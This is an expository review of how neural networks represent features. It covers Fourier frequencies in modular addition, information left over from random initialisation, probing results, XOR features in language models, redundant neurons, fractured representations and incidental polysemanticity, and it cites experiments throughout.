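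If each neuron settles on a frequency independently, a wide network will cover them all by chance. With 512 neurons and 11 equally likely frequencies, the probability of missing any is below 10⁻²⁰. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports a nearly even spread in two-layer networks on a generalised version of the task. Finding every frequency in a wide network is therefore weak evidence that training was maximising the margin, since random starting weights would produce the same result.

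The early-stage analysis also has exceptions. He et al. found that ReLU neurons pick up small amounts of other frequencies, and that squared activations often make training unstable, with a few neurons dominating the output. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) give an account in which the frequencies do affect one another. They describe two-layer networks with tiny starting weights as alternating between two steps. First, each neuron that is still close to zero turns independently towards whatever best matches the remaining error, until one grows large enough to affect the output. Then all the large neurons adjust together to reduce the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and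 the cycle repeats.

In one study of modular addition, each number was represented by a shifted copy of a fixed pattern, and the network was trained with squared error. The network learns the pattern's frequencies one at a time, strongest first. Once a group of neurons has fitted a frequency, that frequency no longer contributes to the error, so the next group aligns with the strongest one left. One experiment used p = 20 and a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, 0.31 and finally zero as the network learns each wave. Gradient descent closely followed this sequence.

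This explains why training would move on to a new frequency instead of making endless copies of the first. It fits Zhang and Bottou's view, because each new feature improves training performance. But with squared error the network must reproduce the whole pattern, so none of the three frequencies is redundant. The usual input code gives each number its own input unit and contains all frequencies at equal strength, so the pattern no longer determines the order in which they are learned. Kunin and colleagues' proof that their two-step description matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks, in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. For modular addition they also assumed that whole groups of neurons become active at once.

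### Why many trained networks use only a few

Other networks learn far fewer than all the possible frequencies. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer, trained at p = 113, that relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing those five reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. A sixth frequency was clearly present in the embedding, the table of learned vectors that represent the input numbers, but later parts of the network made little use of it.

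Other networks have similar numbers of key frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) identifies four in a transformer that learned multiplication modulo 113, a task that becomes addition when you take a kind of logarithm of the inputs. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports six to eight in networks that read their inputs one at a time.

A few frequencies give much of the available margin. At p = 113, with total amplitude held equal, a single frequency gives a margin of 0.0015, Nanda and colleagues' five give 0.48 when weighted equally, and all 56 give 1.01. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of p. By their formula, four random frequencies have at least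 an even chance of giving a margin above 0.1 when p = 113, and twelve do when p is near a million.

The number of frequencies a network learns also depends on its architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number learn all the frequencies, but adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduces the count to roughly the logarithm of p.

The weight norm suggests a possible reason. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a neuron's output is proportional to the square of its length. Dividing a fixed total amplitude among more frequencies therefore increases the margin without changing the sum of squared weights. A trainable embedding adds a third weight to each product, so output grows with the cube of length, and splitting the amplitude equally between two frequencies raises the sum of squares by 26%. Morwani and colleagues' network also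 multiplies three weights, but their norm sums cubes, so the split does not increase it.

With three weights in each product and a fixed sum of squares, spreading the weights equally over n frequencies divides the total amplitude by √n. The margins at p = 113 become 0.0015 for one frequency, 0.22 for Nanda and colleagues' five and 0.13 for all 56, so five frequencies now give a larger margin than the full set. This calculation treats each frequency as a separate part of the network and ignores the details of attention, so it shows only that a preference for large margins can favour either a few frequencies or many.

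The size of the penalty also matters. Nanda and colleagues used strong weight decay and trained on 30% of the possible pairs. Their network quickly memorised those pairs, reaching 100% accuracy on them, but took about 10,000 epochs to answer new pairs correctly, a delay known as grokking. The five-frequency solution developed gradually during that delay, when every training answer was already right. In their experiments, networks trained without regularisation such as weight decay did not grok. Soudry and colleagues point out that a penalty that does not shrink to zero generally does not lead to the largest-margin solution. Theorems about vanishing penalties therefore do not determine how many frequencies such a network should use.

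Changing the learning rule can also change how many frequencies a network depends on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares two networks trained on addition modulo 31, one with a reference rule and one with a rule that equalises credit. Both networks depended mainly on their leading frequencies, but the second spread that dependence over more of them.

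## Information left over from the untrained network

In wide networks trained on modular addition, the random starting weights largely determine which frequency each neuron learns. A trained network can also contain information left over from its starting weights that training neither used nor removed.

In the earlier linear model with two identical inputs, where both inputs and the target equal 1, gradient descent starting from zero ends at (0.5, 0.5). If it starts at (0.3, −0.1) instead, training stops when the weights sum to 1, at (0.7, 0.3). Each step adds the same amount to both weights, so the difference between them stays at its initial value of 0.4.

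This difference has no effect on the loss as long as the two inputs are equal, but it changes the output when they differ. For a new input of (1, −1), the model outputs 0.4, whereas a model trained from zero outputs 0.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the set of such directions the frozen subspace. They split the weights of a linear model into independent directions and showed that the distance left to learn along direction i shrinks like

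e^(−λᵢt/τ),

where λᵢ measures how strongly the training inputs extend along that direction and τ sets the overall speed. If λᵢ is zero, the starting weight stays forever. In the two-input example, the sum of the weights has λ = 2 and the difference has λ = 0. A model with N weights and only P examples has at least N − P frozen directions.

The frozen part can substantially increase error on new data. Suppose a model has twice as many weights as examples, and the labels contain no noise. By Advani and Saxe's formula, if the starting weights are random and as large as the true ones, the final test error is twice what it would be if the weights started at zero. *Minnorm training* (2018) also reports that test error grows with the size of the starting weights under plain gradient descent. A training method that also minimises the weight norm removed this dependence and matched a linear model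 whose frozen weights the researchers had deleted.

### Why larger starting weights leave more behind

Hidden layers have conserved quantities too. Consider a diagonal network that has to output x₁, given two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. If an input's hidden unit has incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, the input contributes uv times its value to the output. The product uv should end at 1 for x₁ and at 0 for x₂. If r is the amount by which uv exceeds its target, gradient flow gives

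du/dt = −rv and dv/dt = −ru, and therefore d(u² − v²)/dt = −2ruv + 2ruv = 0.

The difference u² − v² keeps its starting value, and together with the required product it determines the final values of both weights. The table shows the incoming weights, which determine how strongly the hidden layer encodes each input.

| Both units start at (u, v) | Final u for x₁ | Final u for x₂ | Variance of x₂'s unit relative to x₁'s |
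|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.82 | 1.73 | 91% |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1.01 | 0.17 | 3% |

Both networks reach zero loss. In each, the outgoing weight of x₂'s unit falls to zero, so x₂ no longer affects the output. The loss then no longer depends on the unit's incoming weight, so x₂ remains in the hidden layer. It would disappear from that layer only if the outgoing weight had started at least as large as the incoming weight.

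The first row shows lazy training. The incoming weights barely change, and the network fits the target mostly by adjusting its readout, so the hidden layer still encodes both inputs almost equally. The second row shows rich training. The incoming weight for x₁ grows fivefold, while the one for x₂ shrinks slightly. Gradient flow still doesn't erase x₂, and a probe could read it exactly if there were no noise.

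Simulations of larger networks show the same contrast. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) found that lazy networks spread their inputs over the hidden layer by random projection, while rich networks favoured relevant features over irrelevant ones. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* describes a context-dependent task with pictures of trees. In one garden, a tree's growth depends on how leafy it is, and in the other, on how many branches it has. A lazy network's hidden layer reproduces the full grid of leafiness and branchiness in both gardens, while a rich network compresses whichever feature is irrelevant in the current garden.

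ReLU networks have a similar conservation law because a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the output. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved in *Neural Mechanics* that symmetries of this kind lead to conserved quantities under gradient flow. For each ReLU neuron, the conserved quantity is the sum of its squared incoming weights, including any bias, minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

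Real training takes finite steps, so it doesn't conserve u² − v² exactly. In the diagonal network, one step of size η multiplies this difference by exactly 1 − η²r². For the x₁ unit that starts at (2, 1), the difference shrinks by only about 0.1% over training with η = 0.01, but falls from 3 to 1.68 with η = 0.5. It stops shrinking when the error reaches zero, so part of the initial imbalance remains even with the larger step.

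Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, studied this drift at step sizes large enough to make the weights oscillate during training. For a model whose output is the product of two weights, u and v, they showed that oscillation along a single direction pushes u² − v² towards zero. The difference stops changing when the oscillation ends, usually at a nonzero value.

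Some information left over from the untrained network doesn't show up in the network's activity. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, studied simple linear recurrent networks. Four combinations of weights determine everything such a network does on a task, while six others affect only how it learns. They built two networks that differed only in some of those six. The networks had identical activity and outputs, but when training began, only one network's loss stalled on a plateau.

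They also tested whether these invisible combinations could record past training by training a network on task A, then task B, then A again. All ten combinations returned to their earlier values, because a conserved matrix tied the invisible ones to the starting weights. Adding random noise to the training labels broke the conservation, and the invisible combinations drifted while the visible ones stayed mostly in place.

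Weight decay removes leftover information more directly, because it shrinks every weight and the loss does not restore the unused ones. This can be slow: with plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, an unused weight shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step and takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

### What image classifiers keep and what they suppress

Leftover information matters in practice only if the untrained network encodes something useful, and random weights do this surprisingly well. A random linear layer with at least as many units as inputs almost never loses information, because its weight matrix is nearly always invertible. A ReLU discards negative values, but in a wide layer other neurons with opposite weights preserve them. Engineers have used this in reservoir computing, which passes a signal through a random recurrent network and trains a model on the response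 (*Analyzing analytical methods*, 2020).

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) measured how training changes this initial information. They made two sets of images, controlling every feature. In the Navon set, small copies of one letter form the outline of a different, larger letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The set's 3,250 images vary the rotation and position of the letters. The Trifeature set combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 versions of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images.

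Two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, were trained to classify images by one feature while the others varied independently of it. Each classifier learned 23 letters or seven Trifeature values, and the test images contained values of the irrelevant features that were absent from its training images. Linear probes were then trained on the frozen layers and compared with probes on untrained networks.

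In an untrained AlexNet, probes on the last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25%. On the Trifeature images, probes decoded colour perfectly from both untrained networks, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. Accuracy fell through AlexNet's later, fully connected layers, so random processing loses some information, or at least makes it harder to decode.

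Training made the target feature easier to decode wherever it wasn't already at the ceiling. The irrelevant features became harder to decode than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. This rules out the simplest version of the leftover account, in which training leaves irrelevant features unchanged. The result is closer to what happens in the diagonal network, where x₂ weakens until it no longer affects the output and then stays at that level. The networks also trained with a small weight decay, which may have caused some of the suppression.

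Hermann and Lampinen also compared networks by which images produced similar activity within each one. By this measure, networks trained on one Trifeature task resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different task.

The same study tested what happens when two features both predict the label perfectly. When the features were colour and shape, AlexNet encoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training, although shape alone would have been enough to solve the task. A network trained on shape and texture encoded shape better. In both networks, the feature encoded better after training was the one that probes had decoded better before training.

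The result was similar when only one feature was perfectly reliable. A second, correlated feature stayed as easy to decode as in an untrained network or became harder to decode, and the strength of the correlation made little difference. The second feature became slightly easier to decode than in an untrained network only when it matched the reliable one 90% of the time.

Networks sometimes relied more on an easy feature even when a harder one predicted the label better. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits held an easy feature that a linear layer could extract, and the other 16 held a hard feature that required an XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed only 80% of the time.

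These networks retained only some kinds of irrelevant information. Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it didn't help predict the label, and could decode single input digits with about 80% accuracy. They could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Random layers pass on simple properties of the input, but networks usually have to learn complicated combinations.

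A plausible reason for the preference is that the readout's gradient is larger for features that the hidden layer already encodes strongly, so those features reduce the error first and leave less of it for other features to reduce. The experiments don't isolate this mechanism, because an architecture that makes colour easy to read from random weights may also make it easy to learn from any starting weights. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that untrained decodability may reflect a network's general biases.

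Some irrelevant information is a by-product of processing and can grow stronger from one layer to the next. In *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a game in which the player reports which way a central bird is facing and ignores the birds around it. The direction of the surrounding birds became easier to decode in the middle layers and harder in later ones. This happened both in networks fitted to people's responses and in networks trained only to give the right answer.

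A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a detector that responds to the central bird's direction will also respond to its neighbours' direction. In the networks fitted to people's responses, the middle layers encoded both directions similarly. Later layers moved the two encodings towards perpendicular axes, which lets a readout use one without interference from the other. The networks only partly suppressed the neighbours' direction, which was irrelevant to the task.

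### Sentence models and untrained baselines

In the experiment on verb tense described earlier, much of the information about tense probably came from pretrained word vectors. Ravichander and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random word vectors, which the models updated during training. They also tested for information about whether the subject and object of a sentence were singular or plural.

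From 392,702 training pairs, they kept 69,652 in the past tense, 102,452 with singular subjects and 43,178 with singular objects. They compared models trained on these pairs with models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The table gives the probes' accuracy for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activity over the words. Guessing would score 50%.

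| Property | Trained on mixed values | Trained on one value only |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Removing any use for the property made almost no difference. The other three kinds of sentence model tested gave similar results. The probes couldn't succeed by memorising particular verbs or nouns, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training sentences.

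Ravichander and colleagues then built an artificial task to avoid the complications of natural language. A model reads two strings and decides whether they start with the same letter, a or b. In one version, half of the strings also contain a c at a random position. The c is irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. When they varied the size of the hidden layer from 10 to 600 units, the smaller models solved the task equally well but encoded the c less accurately. Spare capacity thus makes it easier for irrelevant information to remain.

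These comparisons show that the models did not need the information, but they do not show whether training put it there. Comparing a trained model with an untrained copy helps answer that question. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) did this for a network trained to generate molecules that chemists could make and that score highly on a chosen reward. The study probed both networks for chemical properties, using 32,054 molecules. The untrained network came within 0.036 of the trained one's score on every property. On drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586, and on molecular size and weight the untrained network did slightly better. Yet only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed something important that the probes did not detect.

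*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) uses probes to separate information present before training from information that training added, in a network that reads numbers written in base 8. A number's remainder after division by 16 depends only on its last two digits. Probes could read this remainder from a frozen random network, and training did not make it easier to read at any stage. Probes could also read it well above chance from a randomly initialised copy of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Training did help with the leading digit of a computed quantity, which combines several input digits. This digit was easier to decode from the trained network than from the random one early in training, and its decodability kept rising long after the network had learned to answer new examples correctly.

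### XORs of unrelated features

Hermann and Lampinen's small networks lost the XOR feature when the task didn't require it, but large language models sometimes encode XORs of features that seem unrelated.

A linear probe can't compute the XOR of two features from those features alone. If the four possible cases are the corners of a square, the two in which the XOR is true lie at opposite corners, and no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, which gives 75% accuracy if all are equally common. Higher accuracy means the activity contains some nonlinear combination of the features.

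The post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that probes of the language model LLaMA-2-13B detected such XORs with near-perfect accuracy. The inputs were statements that a city is, or is not, in a certain country, each starting with "Alice:" or "Bob:". For one XOR, the probe had to detect whether a statement started with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. It is hard to see why predicting text would require this XOR.

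Random nonlinear mixing could produce such features without any training. Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and take two neurons that compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Their sum is the XOR of a and b, since it is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are equal. A wide random layer contains many neurons that give a and b weights of opposite signs, as these two do.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) proves that if few features are active at once, a wide enough random ReLU layer almost certainly lets a linear readout recover the AND of every pair. For each pair, the readout adds the activations of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. A single active feature contributes equally to both groups on average, so the difference is close to zero unless both features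 are active. The XOR then follows, because it equals a + b − 2(a AND b). Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the readout's error takes four times as many neurons.

A control experiment in the post counts against this explanation for LLaMA. Shuffling the weights within each weight matrix kept their overall statistics but destroyed the structure learned in training. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled model, but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75%. One commenter passed random inputs through ten random ReLU blocks and could read XORs only when each feature appeared many times in the input.

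The control isn't conclusive. It used about 2,400 training statements to fit a probe on 5,120 activity values, so the probe could have fitted noise and missed a weak signal. Hänni and colleagues' theorem also concerns a single layer that receives the features directly, whereas in LLaMA, attention first has to carry the word "Alice" to the end of the statement, where the probe reads the activity.

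Another commenter proposed that XORs come from interference between useful computations. If the same part of the attention mechanism carries both features, carrying one may weaken the other, so the activity for "Alice" differs slightly depending on whether "not" is present. A probe can detect even a small difference if it is consistent. This would explain why the shuffled model failed, since interference needs trained weights that carry both features strongly. The XORs would then be by-products of what the model learned, rather than leftovers from its starting weights.

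Interference fits the evidence from LLaMA better than random mixing alone, but no experiment has tested it directly. The effect is also not universal. A commenter who tried to replicate it on another model, using the sentiment of product reviews, could read each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, probes for the XOR exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

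Either account would make XORs weaker than the features they combine, which may explain why they interfere little with ordinary probes. If b is false in all of a probe's training data, then a and a XOR b are identical there, so the probe could learn either. A probe that learned the XOR would give wrong answers when b is true. But in the post, a probe trained to detect true statements starting with "Alice:" also worked on those starting with "Bob:". *Compressed Computation* (2025) suggests a reason from a toy model in which both a and the XOR are linearly decodable. The weights needed to read the XOR are about 2.4 times as large overall as those needed to read a, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will mostly rely on a.

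## Copies of the same feature across neurons

In a wide layer, many neurons often learn the same feature because gradient descent updates them all using the same error signal. Suppose 100 hidden neurons receive the same input, x = 1, and their contributions must add up to an output of 1. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are equal, so it contributes the square of that weight, as in the earlier model with w = u².

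All the weights therefore grow by the same percentage until the error is gone. If each starts at 0.01, the total output starts at 0.01 and has to grow a hundredfold, so each weight has to grow tenfold. Every weight ends at 0.1, and each neuron supplies 1% of the output. A single neuron could have produced the whole output if its weights had grown to 1, but the error disappears long before any weight gets that large.

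As with frequencies in networks with one hidden layer, splitting the computation of a feature across neurons doesn't change the sum of squared weights, so weight decay doesn't discourage these copies.

With several inputs, the error also changes what each neuron responds to. Neurons that start out responding to similar inputs receive similar updates, so they tend to turn towards the same feature. But this doesn't guarantee copies in deeper networks. In the three-layer diagonal network described earlier, one copy's small initial lead grew until it supplied almost all of the output. Researchers therefore have to measure how much copying happens in practice, both among neurons and among larger parts such as attention heads.

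### Subsets that can replace a whole layer

In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) looked for copies of the same feature in the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the layer's neurons, silenced the rest and measured accuracy without retraining. They drew 500 random subsets of each size.

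One network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST set as odd or even. Two others classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. In each network, neuron subsets above a critical size still classified almost every training example correctly.

| Task | Neurons in the layer | Critical subset size | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
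| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

The digit network's layer was therefore large enough to contain about ten separate groups of neurons that could each replace the whole layer, and the other two layers were large enough for about five each. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe how a layer's activity varies across images. It sets a lower limit on the size of such a group.

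Subsets above the critical size also carried nearly all the information in the layer. Doimo and colleagues fitted a linear map from a subset's activity to the activity of every neuron, and it explained almost all of the variance. The remaining errors were almost uncorrelated across neurons, as random noise would be. Below the critical size, the errors were larger and correlated, which suggests that the subset lacked features that several of the silenced neurons shared.

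Adding neurons to a subset reduced its test error. Above the critical size, the gap between this error and that of an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in the subset, so quadrupling n roughly halved the gap. The gap also fell roughly as 1/√n for separately trained full networks of width n.

If n neurons each encode a feature's value with independent noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in their average is σ/√n. Shared noise doesn't average out. If the noise in every pair of neurons had a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 neurons would reduce the noise to 0.33σ instead of 0.1σ, and no number of neurons would bring it below about 0.32σ.

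The exponent suggests independent noise but does not prove it. Test error is not itself an average, and small random errors in the scores correct some answers while spoiling others. If these effects largely cancel, the excess error should scale with the square of the noise and fall as 1/n. Doimo and colleagues note that earlier work found this faster rate in networks trained without weight decay. They could also follow the 1/√n curve over only a five- to tenfold range of subset sizes. The uncorrelated errors are more direct evidence of independent noise.

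The experiment also doesn't show that individual neurons are copies of one another. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each a different random mixture of the same 12 signals. Almost any 12 neurons could be used to reconstruct the other 88, even if no two neurons were alike. Doimo and colleagues use the word "clones" for groups of neurons, so their result establishes only that a wide layer repeats information.

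### When the copies form

Over the CIFAR-10 network's 200 epochs of training, its reconstruction errors became steadily less correlated until about epoch 160, when the full network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, subsets of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error, and the full network's test error fell slightly further. This fits the earlier finding that cross-entropy loss keeps changing the weights after every training example is classified correctly. But the learning rate was also shrinking towards zero during those epochs, which makes the weights less noisy, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused the improvement.

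Copies did not form without weight decay. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same network without it, the reconstruction errors stayed correlated throughout training, and the excess error of the subsets no longer followed 1/√n. They found the same result with a second architecture. This may be because weight decay removes activity left over from the random starting weights, which a small subset could not reconstruct, but these experiments don't test this explanation. Weight decay can instead reduce copying when features have to transfer to a new task.

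Copies did not form on ImageNet either. The widest network was a ResNet-50 with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, four times the standard number. It still misclassified about 8% of the training images, and even a subset of 4,096 neurons could not reconstruct the whole layer.

Whether copies form also depends on the width of the other layers. Widening only the last layer of a narrow CIFAR-10 network left its test error roughly unchanged. Widening the other layers while keeping the last one at 128 neurons did produce copies, and 16 of those neurons, chosen at random, were then enough to fit the training set.

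In the doctoral thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, dated 2022, Doimo (2025) states more strongly that wide networks learn redundant representations instead of overfitting to chance correlations. The thesis ties the critical subset size to the width at which a full network can first fit all its training data. On this account, extra neurons learn new features up to that width and copy existing ones beyond it. Theoretical work on two-layer networks gives this some support, since with unlimited training data the best wide networks duplicate the key features. But the experiments don't show what the extra neurons would have learned if they had not become copies.

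Copying could also explain why Zhang and Bottou gained more from joining four separately trained networks than from training the four as one. However, they trained on ImageNet, where Doimo and colleagues found no copies.

### Two networks that draw the same picture

Individual neurons are easier to compare in the skull-drawing networks described earlier. Kumar and colleagues used these networks to argue for the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that training towards a fixed objective tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces (fracture) and mix pieces of unrelated concepts (entanglement). Ideally, a network would instead have a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent regularities separate.

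The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors 15 images at a time and let them choose which to breed. The networks started simple, and the site's evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, changed the weights of the networks that generated the chosen images and occasionally added neurons and connections. Visitors had no set target and could build on one another's images.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performed exactly the same computation. They replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the same image. Because the two networks had the same architecture, SGD could in principle have found the evolved solution.

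The evolved skull network contained only 24 distinct activity patterns. Left-right symmetry appeared in its early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. The SGD network used far more patterns, many of them unlike any part of a skull, and became symmetric only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opened and closed the mouth, while changing single weights in the SGD network distorted the whole image. Networks for a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

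A network that draws a butterfly's left and right wings with separate mechanisms has learned the same pattern twice. This redundancy differs from the copies in Doimo and colleagues' classifiers because removing either mechanism would spoil one wing and raise the loss.

### Objections and follow-up experiments

Individual neurons may be the wrong units to examine, because a layer can encode a tidy feature along a direction that mixes many neurons. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the SGD network's activity along its directions of greatest variation, but the patterns became only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, and again only the evolved network produced meaningful variations. Networks with only ReLUs were fractured too, so the result did not depend on Picbreeder's unusual mix of activation functions.

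The choice of comparison is harder to defend. Each target image was the output of an evolved network, so a tidy solution was certain to exist. People had also spent many generations choosing pictures they found interesting, while SGD received only the finished image. The difference may therefore come from the fixed target rather than from gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT itself, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals.

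*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation without experiments. Later parts of the model can compensate for an untidy encoding, as with the invertible matrix Q, so the loss does not favour a tidy one. This explains why fractured solutions are possible, but not why gradient descent would favour them.

Three images are also a small sample, and people curated the process that produced them. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* and test whether gradient descent can find tidier solutions. They kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised the other weights and retrained it. Some neurons developed symmetric patterns, but the network did not recover the full evolved solution.

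Do and colleagues then searched each layer of a trained network for duplicate neurons, meaning pairs with very similar activity patterns. They deleted one neuron from each pair at random, retrained the rest and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed clearer and more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect. The duplicates may have hidden some of the structure in the original network, but retraining after each round could also have created it. The method gave similar results on images from outside Picbreeder, though the results were weaker on scenes with varied backgrounds.

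*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak et al., 2026), whose authors include two of the hypothesis's original proponents, repeats the butterfly comparison with an extra loss. A second network was trained to compress each neuron's activity pattern into two numbers and reconstruct it, while the first network had to draw the butterfly and keep this reconstruction error low. The first network produced a nearly identical picture with visibly more regular internal patterns. The experiment shows that gradient descent can reach more regular solutions without an evolutionary search. It doesn't explain why ordinary training produces irregular patterns, because the extra loss rewards regularity directly. A version of the extra loss also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. Combined with weight decay, it cut the median number of training steps needed to answer new problems to about a twelfth.

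A fractured representation matters in practice if it affects what the network can learn next. Consider two networks that compute |x|:

k·(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) with k = 1, and a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) with a = b = 1.

Suppose further training uses only positive inputs and raises the slope to 1.2. Changing *k* raises the slope on both sides, so the function stays symmetric, whereas changing *a* leaves the slope on the left unchanged.

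Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran tests of this kind on hand-built networks for |x| and on Picbreeder networks. They repeatedly trained each network towards a new pattern and back, using only part of the input range, and then measured the damage over the rest of the range. The unified networks forgot substantially less than SGD-trained networks that had started with the same output. However, the unified networks could easily express the new patterns, and larger or incompatible changes broke their structure. Lehman and Stanley also note that the data may allow several unified solutions. For example, |x| between −1 and 1 is also one section of a repeating triangle wave.

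The evidence from large models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used different mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues argue that a model can still be fractured in this way when its answers are right. If so, correct answers aren't evidence against fracture, and testing for it requires looking inside the model.

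*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that if the process behind the data consists of independent parts, a transformer can track each part in its own set of directions. For ten parts with two states each, this takes 10 dimensions instead of the 1,024 that a joint representation would need. Those directions could still be spread over many neurons, so the representation could also contain copies of the same feature.

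### Several features on one neuron

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is that the network has more features to represent than neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that polysemanticity can also arise by accident when the network has more than enough neurons to represent every feature.

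The post *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report of this work, describes a network that has to reproduce n inputs as n outputs through m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n. Each training example switches on a single input. An L1 penalty on the hidden activity pulls every weight towards zero at the same rate, while the error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until each feature is left with a single neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight for that feature.

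For any two features, the probability that the same neuron starts out strongest for both is 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature also triggers the other's output, and training on the resulting error removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron can represent both. With weights of 1 and −1, feature A gives the neuron an activity of 1 and feature B gives it −1. The ReLU at each output sets the negative signal for the wrong feature to zero, so the network makes no error and training leaves both features on the neuron.

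With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and about half of the collisions involve opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly n²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. The formula fitted experiments across this range of widths fairly well. Avoiding such collisions altogether would take roughly n² neurons.

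The result depends on features rarely appearing together. If A and B were both present, their contributions to the shared neuron would cancel and both outputs would be zero. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemantic neurons would mostly disappear if features appeared together often enough, and one of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely appear together. The L1 penalty is also uncommon in ordinary training, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that noise can have a similar effect and that the researchers observed the mechanism in trained models. A neuron's responses alone are therefore not enough to tell whether it is polysemantic by accident or because the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own.

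*Incidental polysemanticity* suggests using redundancy to separate features that share a neuron. One would duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. Ideally, the two copies would then diverge until each represented one feature.

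## Attention heads that do the same job

Attention heads can also do the same job as one another. A Transformer's attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head compares a query with the keys from earlier positions and copies information from the positions that match best. Every head adds its output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input and that the readout turns into a score for each possible next token.

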